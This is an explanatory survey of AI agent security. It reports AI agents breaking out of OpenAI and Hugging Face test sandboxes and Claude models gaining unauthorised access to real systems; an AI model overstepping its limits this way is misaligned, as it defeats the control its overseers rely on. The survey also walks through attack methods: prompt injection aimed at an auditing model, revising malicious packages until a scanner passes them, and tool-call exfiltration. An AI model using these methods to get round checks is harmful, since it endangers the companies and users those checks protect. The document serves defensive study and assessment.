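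Source review and live testing can also work together. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) first traces a route through the source code from a tool's input to a dangerous operation. It then sends an agent ordinary-looking requests, revising each after it fails, until the hostile input gets through and has a visible effect. The second step matters because models often rewrite a strange input into a harmless one before passing it to the tool, so an attacker can't always exploit a flaw in the code through the agent.

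Sun and colleagues compared their method with two other scanners on 130 flawed servers and 130 that experts had judged free of such flaws.

| Scanner | Main evidence | Flawed servers missed | Clean servers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | Source code, then live attacks | 10 | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | Live tests without source code | 83 | 56 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | Tool descriptions and server details | 95 | 32 |

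Cisco's scanner missed so many because the flaws were in code it didn't read. However, the comparison favours VIPER-MCP because it had first discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 flawed servers. If it found all 67 again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or 16%, about twice its published miss rate of 7.7%.

### Scanning a skill package

AI-Infra-Guard never runs a skill while scanning it. It first indexes the skill's files and searches them for clues, such as a command that downloads and runs a program or code that reads stored passwords. The clues only direct the model to the relevant files, where it decodes any disguised text and compares what the skill does with what it claims to do. Reading a file of passwords may be normal for a skill that manages configurations but is suspicious for a calculator.

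The scanner also checks download addresses and program files against Tencent's records of known threats. It then classifies the package as normal, suspicious or malicious. A package is suspicious if its behaviour is risky but its author's intent is unclear. For example, a script that downloads and runs an installer could come from an honest developer or an attacker.

### Protecting the auditing model

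An auditing model reads text that an attacker may have written, so it can itself be attacked through prompt injection. A malicious package might include a comment that the security team has already approved it and the scan is complete. In AI Now's experiment, similar text led coding agents to run a malicious program during a security review.

AI-Infra-Guard tells its model to treat files and tool responses as data, ignore any instructions in them, and never end a scan because of them. Its software also limits what a misled model can do. Text from the material under review cannot add tasks or end the scan, and the file-reading tool can open only files inside the project. The source reviewer also has a command-line tool for searching code, which needs the same restriction because commands can open files.

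The limits in the software are the stronger protection because they hold even when the model has been fooled. The instructions depend on the model ignoring hostile text, as did most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Even with both protections, the model could still judge a malicious package to be harmless. To measure that risk, testers could scan the same malicious packages with and without text aimed at the auditor and compare how many pass.

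### How accurate the scanners are

Tencent's team built a benchmark called SkillTrustBench, with 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 public skills. Its leaderboard shows how the scanner AI-Infra-Guard performs when it runs on different models. With Claude Opus 4.6, it caught 99.7% of bad packages and wrongly flagged 6.6% of good ones. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it caught 96.4% and wrongly flagged 1.2%, and with GPT-5.5 it caught 99.0% and wrongly flagged 18.7%. These rates are consistent with a test of about 390 bad packages and 166 good ones, far fewer than the full benchmark, so the 1.2% probably represents two false alarms.

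In a study led from the University of Utah, Yang, Ying and colleagues independently tested AI-Infra-Guard and five other scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections, some found in public directories and some written by researchers. The results below use the model that gave each scanner its best balance of errors.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
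|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | Fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Fixed rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |

The scanner used by ClawHub, a large public directory of skills, raised no false alarms but missed more than nine in ten malicious skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of 9,740 skills, found the same pattern across current scanners, which avoid false alarms largely by missing more malicious skills.

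A scanner's accuracy also depends on where the test skills come from. AI-Infra-Guard, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, caught 96.2% of bad packages on Tencent's leaderboard and 93.3% of the malicious skills that the Utah group sampled from the same benchmark. It caught 79.8% across all seven collections, but only nine of 95 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had found in public directories. The scanner did better on those 95 with other models, but even with the best of the three that the Utah group tried, it missed more than a quarter.

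The Utah group examined 412 misses by AI-Infra-Guard, counting each model's separately. In 324 of them, the scanner had identified the harmful part but then dismissed it during the review stage, which is meant to remove false alarms. Sometimes it did so on the grounds that the package contained no executable code, although an agent could have followed the written instructions.

Across the scanners, false alarms often came from judging an action without considering its purpose. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending a password-like key to the service that had issued it, which is how such services normally recognise their users. Yang, Ying and colleagues reduced such errors by adding instructions to skill-vetter about when to dismiss a finding and when not to. On 300 fresh skills from one benchmark, using GPT-5.4, its average number of false alarms fell from 66 to 9 and its misses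 from 11 to 6.

A single scan can also be unreliable even when average results look stable. The group ran AI-Infra-Guard three times with Qwen3.6 on the skills from Liu and colleagues' collection, and the scanner's verdict changed at least once for 64% of them.

### How many public tools are flawed or malicious

To estimate how common flaws are in MCP servers, Sun and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, and kept 39,884 projects that contained such servers. VIPER-MCP found 106 previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 376 projects. In each case, an agent triggered the flaw and produced a visible effect. The true number is probably higher, because the method looks for only three types of flaw and counts only those it can trigger.

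Padilla, an independent researcher, tested servers running on the public internet in July 2026. Padilla searched eleven sources, including software directories and internet-wide scans, and confirmed 640 live servers. Tests of 414 of them found 68 reportable flaws, or about 16 per 100 servers. Padilla reviewed the strongest signals by hand and built a working demonstration of each serious flaw before reporting it. The rate is far higher than Sun and colleagues' partly because Padilla tested for more kinds of flaw, including faulty settings that don't appear in source code.

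About 92% of the servers Padilla tested did not use OAuth, a standard way to grant limited access, but some of them required another kind of key. In one scan, 106 of 464 servers let anyone use their tools without credentials. Three days later, 193 of the 464 had disappeared, so this kind of survey goes out of date within days.

Malicious skills are harder to count than carelessly written ones. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two public directories. Pattern matching and a language model flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two reviewers independently examined the 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. One attacker was responsible for more than half of the malicious skills.

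That share is a lower bound. The researchers checked a tenth of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed and judged 1.9% of them to be attacks their tests had missed, which suggests about 80 more in total. Another 93% contained code that never activated during the 60-second test, so its effect remained unknown. Any snapshot of a directory also leaves out malicious skills that the directory has already removed, as *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) acknowledges about its own survey.

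Yang, Ying and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious, because they required evidence that the author meant to harm the user. They classed 34 as benign and the rest as risky or unclear, although the directories had removed all 157. Duplicates also affect the count. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, mostly from a few large campaigns, and the Utah group had 193 left after removing copies.

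The number of skills that scanners flag is a poor substitute for any of these counts. The Utah group collected ClawHub's published scan results for about 84,000 skills and found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of them. According to *Context Matters* (2026), the share reported as suspicious ranges from 6% to 46.8% across three directories. Differences this large are probably due partly to the scanners, though some directories may well contain more malicious skills than others.

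### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious tools are rare. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 tools in a directory are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 450 malicious tools and 950 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
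| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 1,400 alarms are correct, or 32%. The scanner also misses 50 malicious tools, which make up about 0.6% of those that pass. That sounds small, but an agent may have many tools. If the company gives its agent 20 tools drawn at random from those that passed, the chance that at least one is malicious is

1 − (1 − 50/8,600)²⁰ ≈ 11%

Without the scanner, an agent's chance of having at least one malicious tool would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The scanner removes most of that risk, but about one agent in nine would still have a malicious tool.

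The 5% is an assumption, and Liu and colleagues' count suggests a much lower figure. If 0.16% of the tools were malicious, the directory would contain 16 malicious tools. The same scanner would then raise about 69 false alarms for every correct one. The chance that an agent with 20 approved tools had a malicious one would fall to about 0.4%. Staff who found that nearly every warning was false might start ignoring them all, including the correct ones.

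Wang, Wang and colleagues' scanner shows this effect. On a benchmark of 200 skills, it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms on their collection of 150,108 public skills. It actually flagged only 620, so it was evidently less prone to false alarms on ordinary skills than on the benchmark. Manual review confirmed 400 of those as malicious, but the other 220, more than a third, were not confirmed. The researchers did not review the remaining 149,488 skills by hand, so these results don't show how many malicious skills the scanner missed.

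The 11% is also based on the assumptions that the company picks its tools at random and that attackers don't react to the scanner. Employees tend to choose tools with familiar names, which helps only if the names are genuine. The most prolific attacker in Liu and colleagues' study imitated known brands. Attackers can also download an open-source scanner such as AI-Infra-Guard and revise a package until it passes. The 90% may not hold against those attackers, and the harm then depends on what the rest of the system lets a malicious tool do.

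## Assessing the infrastructure that runs the model

A malicious tool that gets past a scanner can reach only the files and passwords available on the machine where it runs. That machine is part of the infrastructure, which also includes everything that stores, runs and supplies the model.

| Component | What it does | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software, such as Ollama or vLLM | Loads the model and answers requests | Free use of expensive hardware, and sometimes a copy of the model |
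| Gateway, such as LiteLLM | Passes requests to model providers and holds the keys that pay for them | The keys, and a view of every request |
| Console or workflow tool, such as Dify | Lets staff build and control agents | Control of the agents, and in some tools the ability to run code |
| Training and tracking systems | Hold data, experiments and passwords | The data, and a chance to tamper with a model before its release |
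| Stored weights | Hold the numbers that make up the trained model | A copy that works without the developer's limits or monitoring |
| Isolation around the agent's code | Confines the programs an agent runs | A way into the company's other machines |

A company that rents its model from a developer has no weights to protect, but it may still have to protect a gateway, a console and a machine where its agent runs code. A company that downloads a model has to check the file as well as guard it, because some model files can contain code. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains that malicious code hidden in such a file runs when somebody loads the model.

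Operators can easily leave this software open to the internet by following its instructions. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) traces much of the problem to developers who assume a trusted network and leave customers to provide one. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but its documented set-up for several users opens it to the whole network. Ray, which spreads work across many computers, has a control page without a login because its developers expect it to be behind a firewall.

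### Scanning for known flaws

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard checks this layer mainly with fixed rules, whereas it uses language models to audit tools and skill packages. It has 107 identification rules and 1,443 vulnerability rules, covering 75 components. Yang and colleagues at Tencent note that these counts measure the scanner's scope, not its effectiveness.

Suppose the company scans one of its own servers. The scanner first requests pages from the server and compares the responses with its identification rules. The rule for Dify, for example, checks for Dify's name in the page title or for Dify's icon.

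Once the scanner identifies the component, it sends another request to find the version. AI software often doesn't follow a standard format for version labels. The model-running program llama.cpp uses build numbers such as b7824, while other projects publish development snapshots or label a release "latest". The scanner converts these labels into ordinary numbers that it can compare.

It then checks the version number against the vulnerability rules. A typical rule describes a flaw in every version before 0.8.0, so a server reporting 0.7.4 would match. Of the 1,443 rules, 1,356 have a version condition like this. The other 87 apply whenever the component is present, in some cases because the flaw affects every version.

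Yang and colleagues grade the findings by how directly the scanner observed the problem.

| Grade | What the scanner observed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The exposed content, such as a configuration file containing a password | Whether the password still works |
| Version-based | A version number in the affected range | Whether this copy of the software has the flaw |
| Inferred | Only that the component is present | Whether the flaw affects this version and set-up |

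When the scanner can't read a component's version number, it ignores which versions each flaw affects and reports every known flaw for that component. This avoids missing a real flaw, but a fully updated server that hides its version could receive a long list of warnings about old flaws. The scanner also calculates a security score by deducting points for each finding according to severity. Two servers with the same score may therefore have different problems, such as a publicly exposed password on one and a flaw that the scanner has only inferred on the other.

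### When the version number is misleading

A version match can be wrong even when the scanner reads the number correctly. Suppose the company's server runs version 0.7.4 of a program, and version 0.8.0 fixed a serious flaw. The company gets the program from a Linux distributor that doesn't want to force the new version's many other changes on its customers. The distributor copies only the fix into the old version, a practice called backporting, and ships the result as package 0.7.4-2. The program still reports its version as 0.7.4, so the scanner wrongly flags it as vulnerable.

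The scanner compares version 0.7.4 with version 0.8.0 and reports a flaw that is no longer there. To find the mistake, an assessor has to look up the package on the machine itself or run a harmless test for the flaw.

Linux distributors routinely backport security fixes to older software versions, so judging whether a server is patched by its version number could give wrong results for many servers. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), a survey of public AI services, found that the most common identifiable combination of operating system and web server was Ubuntu with nginx 1.18.0, on 7,242 services. Ubuntu adds security fixes to its packages without changing the nginx version number, so that version number alone doesn't show which of those services have the fixes.

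AI-Infra-Guard can also miss a vulnerable server, because it treats the label "latest" as newer than any numbered version. A server installed from the "latest" release a year ago and never updated would match no rule about old versions, whatever flaws it had.

Researchers can estimate how often a scanner is wrong by checking a sample of its findings by hand. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) did this with 414 findings from a code scan of 14,353 MCP servers. The scanner had reported at least one high-severity problem in 11.1% of the servers, and correcting for false alarms lowered that figure.

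### What a scan cannot find

A scanner of this kind checks servers against a list of known problems, so it can't find a flaw that nobody has listed. Attackers do try methods that are not on such lists. Hammouchi and Lenzini built a decoy, InferD, that imitates AI servers using prepared answers and records whatever visitors send without running it. During the first deployment, three sources sent it a program for stealing cloud passwords, using a LiteLLM feature meant for testing connections to MCP servers. The attack didn't match any single known flaw at the time, but InferD saved the program because it also flags general signs of attack, such as embedded code. Three sources are too few to show how common the attack was, and a decoy can't show how often it worked on real servers.

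A scan run from the internet also misses servers behind the company's firewall, which an intruder could reach from an employee's computer. It can't show whether an intruder has already copied the company's passwords or whether a program run by the agent could escape its isolation.

The results can also go out of date even if the company changes nothing. *Same Name, Different Server* found 370 MCP servers that their operators had moved to a different host while keeping the same registered name. A scan of the old host would not cover the new one.

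### How many AI servers are exposed

In April 2025, Hou and colleagues used an internet-wide search engine to find 320,102 public services running 15 kinds of AI software. A public service may still require a login, so the researchers tested samples of 13 kinds by sending requests without a login, and the results varied widely.

| Software | Public services | Services sampled | Share that answered without a login |
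|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 80% |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 381 | 0.5% |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 14% |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 3% |

The samples allow a rough estimate of how many services were open:

open services ≈ Σ over kinds of software · (public services × share of the sample that answered)

Across all 13 kinds, this gives about 133,000 open services out of 312,000, or 43%. Ollama accounts for about 94% of the open services, so most of the problem came from how people set up a single program. About two-thirds of the sampled Ollama services responded to the command for downloading a new model, and 28% responded to the command for deleting one.

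There were probably fewer machines than listed services, because 6,206 of the services, all under one domain name, shared two internet addresses. Some of the servers may also have been decoys like InferD.

Other counts of Ollama servers differ by a factor of more than 100. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the commercial security research group SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, counted every host observed over 293 days. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated a search that Cisco's security researchers had run seven months earlier on the same search engine.

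| Count | Method | Ollama servers found |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, April 2025 | One search engine, FOFA | 155,423 |
| Cisco, September 2025 | Another search engine, Shodan | 1,139 |
| SentinelLABS, over 293 days | Repeated scans | 175,108 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, April 2026 | Shodan, same search as Cisco | Over 25,000 |

These figures can't establish a trend. The increase between the two Shodan searches came partly from Shodan's improved detection of Ollama. SentinelLABS's total is cumulative, and 36% of its hosts appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations, so that figure is a better guide to how many servers an attacker could rely on.

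SentinelLABS also found that 48% of the hosts advertised that they could call tools, and it rates this as the most serious risk when a server has no login. However, this shows only that a model can request tools, so the share of hosts with dangerous tools connected could be much lower.

### The LiteLLM compromise

An attacker can also get into a company's infrastructure by tampering with software before the company installs it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) of the widely used gateway LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public directory of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions searched the user's machine for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers.

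The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's automated build system ran without specifying which version to use, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, believe that a compromised copy of Trivy read LiteLLM's publishing passwords, which were available to every step of the build. They have since begun separating the steps and replacing the permanent passwords with short-lived ones.

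PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM's developers say the versions were available for only about 40 minutes. The longer period fits the download count better, because people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or only 68,000 times in 40 minutes across all versions. The number of victims is probably much smaller than the number of downloads, since one company's automated systems may download the same package many times.

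A version scan would have been little help during those hours, because nobody had yet written a rule for the malicious versions. Schaumann (2026) circulated the official advisory on a security mailing list the next day, in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, after PyPI had removed the packages. A typical rule, which treats older versions as dangerous, would also have been wrong, because version 1.82.6 was clean. Reviewing LiteLLM's public source code wouldn't have worked either, because the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI without changing the source code. Comparing the published package with the source code could have revealed the difference, and LiteLLM later used this method to check its earlier releases.

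A scan after the attack could also give false reassurance. If the company with the mail-reading agent had installed version 1.82.8 that morning and replaced it with a clean version the next week, a later scan would find nothing wrong, but the attackers might still have the company's passwords.

An assessor would do better to check how the company installs software. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations automatically took the newest version. LiteLLM's official ready-made server package specified exact versions of its components, and its users were unaffected. PyPI also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release. That wait would have kept out both malicious versions, though urgent security fixes need an exception.

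### Security levels for model weights

For a company that develops models, the weights may be the most valuable files in the infrastructure. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of data and computing, but a thief who copies the weights needs only enough computing to run them. In 2024, the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, defined by the attackers each should be able to stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal groups and dishonest insiders, and SL5 should stop a state that has made the theft a top priority.

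RAND (2024) based the scheme on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts. The researchers listed ways to steal weights (38, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*) and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. These estimates are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND then recommended a set of protective measures for each level.

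One common measure limits how fast data can leave the building where the weights are stored. A file of one terabyte contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so the time needed to send it out is

at 1 gigabit per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

at 10 megabits per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days

The lower limit gives security staff more than a week to notice the theft. An assessor can test the limit by trying to send out a dummy file of the same size.

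Developers disclose little about which level they have reached. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company will maintain or improve its own ASL-3 standard. When Anthropic introduced that standard in 2025, its protections for weights were aimed at non-state attackers. The 2026 policy mentions RAND's SL4 among its industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Among outside estimates, *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, puts most of them between SL2 and SL3 and says they don't state this publicly.

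RAND defines its levels by resistance to attack, but most public evidence describes the controls in place. Anthropic's description of ASL-3 lists limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for sensitive actions, and restrictions on the software that staff can run. Those controls make theft harder, but listing them doesn't show that a criminal group would fail, so a claim to have reached SL3 is closer to a prediction than a test result.

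A developer could test that prediction by hiring a team with the skills and budget of a criminal group to steal a dummy file stored exactly like the weights. If the team failed, that would be evidence that the storage resists attackers with that budget, although a different team might still succeed. SL5 would be far harder to test because few testers could match the resources of a determined state. RAND has since outlined ways for governments or an industry group to certify developers' security. A certificate would show tested resistance only if the inspectors had tried to break in, not just checked the controls.

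The levels also cover only the theft of weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor. A high level of weight security would not rule out such a breach, because people can misuse a model without copying its weights.

### Isolation around the agent's code

An agent that writes and runs code needs a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep faulty or malicious programs away from the company's other systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the sandbox must also hold if the model itself attacks it, just as an operating system must withstand any request from a hostile program.

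The 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face showed why it matters to assess the infrastructure that runs a model. The agents were skilled enough to find weak isolation in OpenAI's test environments that a less capable model might never have found.

A sandbox can also fail because somebody set it up incorrectly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had reached the internet because another organisation's test environment was misconfigured. A scan for outdated software might miss such a mistake, since every program involved could be up to date.

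To test isolation, an assessor can put a highly skilled model inside a copy of the sandbox, place a harmless marker outside it, and tell the model to reach the marker. The copy needs its own outer barrier in case the model succeeds. Models that can break into a network as well defended as Zero Energy are suitable attackers, provided the assessor turns off their safeguards. If the model reaches the marker, the isolation has failed. If it doesn't, the result applies only to that model and budget, and the company would have to repeat the test before giving its agent a more capable model.

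## Combining the parts into a judgement about the whole system

Suppose the company with the mail-reading agent has assessed each part of its system separately. Testers hijacked the model in 2% of campaigns, where a campaign is everything one attacker tries against the company. The software that checks the agent's actions missed 10% of the harmful actions testers gave it. An exposed server offers a separate route to the same files, and attacks on it succeeded in 5% of campaigns. The managers want a single figure for the chance that a campaign succeeds.

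The average of the three rates is 5.7%, which is close to the right answer only by coincidence, because an average ignores how the parts are connected. An attacker who goes through the model has to hijack it and also get past the check, whereas breaking into the server is enough by itself. If the company shut down the server, the real chance of a breach would fall to about 0.2%, but the average would fall only to 4%.

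### The total and its bounds

Let *h* be the chance of hijacking the model, *m* the chance that the check misses the harmful act, and *s* the chance of breaking in through the server. If the three are independent,

model route = h × m = 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%

either route = 1 − (1 − hm)(1 − s) = 1 − 0.998 × 0.95 ≈ 5.2%

Making the model ten times harder to hijack would lower the total only to about 5.0%, while halving the server's rate would lower it to 2.7%. A developer could therefore publish a much lower attack success rate for its model without making this company noticeably safer.

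The failures may not be independent. If the check is itself a language model, wording that fools the agent may fool the check too. At worst, the check misses every harmful act that a hijacked model attempts, and the model route succeeds in all 2% of campaigns. At best, the check catches every such act and misses only others, so the model route never succeeds:

0 ≤ model route ≤ min(h, m) = 2%

The two routes can also overlap. If one route works only in campaigns where the other does too, the total is the larger of the two rates. If they never work in the same campaign, the total is their sum:

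max(model route, s) ≤ either route ≤ model route + s

The total is therefore between 5% and 7% (2% + 5%). Shared weaknesses increase the risk when an attack needs both the model and the check to fail, but reduce it when either route is enough, because the same attackers can then use both routes and need only one.

Testing the parts together narrows the range. If testers gave the check only the acts that hijacked models had attempted, and it still missed 10%, the model route would be 0.2% and the total would be between 5% and 5.2%. The upper bound covers only these two routes, so another route, such as a malicious tool, could push the true figure higher.

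### Enforcing rules outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules outside it, much as an operating system checks each program's requests. In the worked example, engineers would concentrate on the check and the server, and replace a probabilistic check with rules that always block certain actions.

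The position relies on several old principles of computer security. Under least privilege, each component gets only the permissions its task requires, so an agent that summarises mail can read messages but not send them. Complete mediation requires every action to pass through the reference monitor, so a monitor on the mail tool isn't enough if the agent can also send data by running a command or loading a web address.

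Information flow control tracks data after an agent has read it. For example, an agent may be allowed both to read the payroll file and to send email, so permissions alone would not stop it from leaking payroll data by email. With information flow control, the system labels the payroll data confidential, copies that label to anything derived from it, and refuses to send labelled data outside the company.

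Labels are hard to track through a language model because it mixes everything it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that, at present, the only safe assumption is that an output carries the labels of all the inputs. Once an agent had spent a morning reading mail and files, everything it wrote would count as both confidential and untrusted, and a strict monitor would block most of its work.

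### Eleven real attacks

To support their position, the researchers examined eleven published attacks on agents and recorded which principles each one violated.

| Principle | Attacks that violated it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | Text planted in ChatGPT's memory made it send later conversations to an attacker |
| Least privilege | 6 | The coding agent Devin could make its entire file system public |
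| Complete mediation | 3 | Command-line tools passed hidden control codes from a model to the user's terminal |
| Protection of the enforcing software | 2 | The coding agent Amp could edit its own list of permitted commands |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | A web page tricked an agent into pasting a command into a terminal |

An attack on Claude Code shows how small a gap in a system's defences can be. It asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running one that tests whether another computer is reachable. That command first looks up the other computer's address, and an attacker could hide a stolen password in the lookup.

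These cases are good evidence that real products lacked basic controls around the model, but weaker evidence about how often each principle fails. Ten of the eleven come from one blog, Embrace The Red, which is also listed among the paper's affiliations. The counts are approximate, because the paper describes violations in two attacks that its table omits. The paper also explains how the principles could have stopped each attack, but nobody tested this by rebuilding the products and attacking them again.

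### The case for more robust models

Rules enforced outside the model work only if somebody can write them. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. But an agent learns its task in conversation, and the task may change as it works. An employee who asks an agent to "sort out my trip" hasn't said which websites it may use or what it may spend. Rules about "sensitive" information also depend on context that a formal policy can't easily express. If a second model writes the policy, the protection depends on a model again.

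*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that revised its planted text after seeing which versions worked. Attacks succeeded much more often when users let the material the agent read determine what it should do than when they named the action themselves. Defences that restrict an agent's actions need a clear statement of what it is supposed to do, but Ma and colleagues note that people's requests are typically less precise.

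If the agent asks its user whenever the policy is unclear, users tire of the questions and start approving everything. Monitoring the agent's actions also can't prevent every harm. If a hijacked model tells an employee that a fraudulent invoice is genuine, the monitor won't block the message, and the employee may pay the invoice.

These are strong reasons to keep making models more robust, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that robust models reduce the burden on other defences. But these reasons don't show that robustness is enough. When a task requires more freedom, the company depends more on the model, and it matters more that the remaining rules hold.

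Another objection is that a sufficiently capable model will break out of any containment. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face break-ins, the agents' sandboxes blocked direct internet connections but let them download software through a shared service. That service could make outside requests for the agents, and agents in separate test runs could leave data there for each other. The researchers attribute the failure to incomplete mediation, meaning that some paths out of the sandboxes were not controlled, rather than to containment itself. That is a fair description of what happened, but almost any escape can be described that way afterwards. To test the claim, developers would have to list every path out of a system before anyone attacks it.

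### Checking that every action passes the monitor

Enforcing security outside the model makes part of the assessment a yes-or-no question. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists the three classical requirements for a reference monitor: the system must always consult it, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify.

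An assessor can test the first requirement without hijacking the model. They list every way the agent could affect something, including files, network connections, commands, messages and stored memories. They then attempt a harmless action of each kind and compare the computer's record of what happened with the monitor's log:

coverage = effects that the monitor approved ÷ all effects that occurred

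If a monitor's coverage is below 100%, some actions bypass it. Coverage of 99% may be no better than 50% if an attacker can use the remaining path.

This result stays valid when the company changes models, as long as the list of paths is complete, but a more skilled model might find a path that the assessor missed. Rules are also easier to improve safely than models, because tightening a policy never permits an action that it previously blocked, whereas retraining a model can make it worse at resisting some attacks.

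*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compared the protections in four popular open-source agents and found gaps of this kind. IronClaw, which its developers designed for security, confined the tools it ran directly but not those it reached through an MCP server. NemoClaw placed the whole agent in a sandbox and was the only one of the four to filter network traffic across all channels, but it let an attacker redirect trusted tools to untrusted programs. All four agents mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input.

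Even with full coverage, testers have to attack the system, because an attacker may find a harmful action that the policy permits. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most published results for these monitors come from testing against fixed lists of attacks, which also made earlier defences look strong. They tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and inputs. On a small model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

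Ma and colleagues' attacker also did no better than the fixed attacks against Progent with GPT-4o mini, although it did better against four other defences that had nearly stopped the fixed attacks. The two studies suggest that fixed rules are harder to get around than detectors. But both results come from weak models, and Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten attack template.

### What a proof can establish

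A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, but only within its assumptions. It might show that a monitor always enforces its policy, but not that the policy is right.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows that the result also depends on how the proof defines security. In one example, Alice authorises her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails the assistant an order to send the calendar, without requesting a meeting, and the assistant obeys. Dongol's definition compares this assistant with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys planted instructions. The attacker could have obtained the calendar from the imaginary assistant by requesting a meeting, so the real one leaks nothing extra and counts as secure, even though it did something Alice had not authorised.

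If the assistant also knows a password reset code and obeys an order to include it, the proof fails, because no meeting request would have revealed the code. Whether a system is secure also depends on what the attacker can observe. Dongol describes an agent that may send only the exact replies Alice has approved. This agent is secure against an attacker who sees the messages and their order, but not against one who can also measure when they arrive, because a reply that arrives early reveals something about her private data.

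One of Dongol's theorems shows how to protect any agent that fixes its plan before reading outside text. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could use. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers only one tool call and that the point at which the model obeys is fixed beforehand. The method also limits what the agent can do. For example, an agent that loses its mail tool after reading an email can't reply to it. A monitor that refused everything would get a perfect security result, just as a model that refused everything would in a security test.

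### Security against usefulness

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built an agent with formal guarantees and tested both its security and its usefulness. They designed a small programming language in which every piece of data carries a label showing whether it is secret or untrusted. They proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that programs written in it respect those labels, except where a program contains an explicit exception that a reviewer can inspect. The proofs cover the same software that runs the agent.

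Attacks on the RANDORI agent succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs in the banking section of AgentDojo, or about 0.15%. The theorem guarantees only that information flows as the labels and exceptions allow, so an attack can still succeed through a harmful action that the rules permit. RANDORI completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, a well-known earlier system, did when CaMeL's policy checks were switched off. Switching those checks on halved CaMeL's usefulness.

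CaMeL uses one model to write a program from the user's request and another, which cannot take actions, to read outside text. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where its data came from. Garby and colleagues found a gap in this tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret condition causes the program to change it, but a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. Testing with ordinary attacks would probably miss this leak, so somebody has to find it by reasoning about the program.

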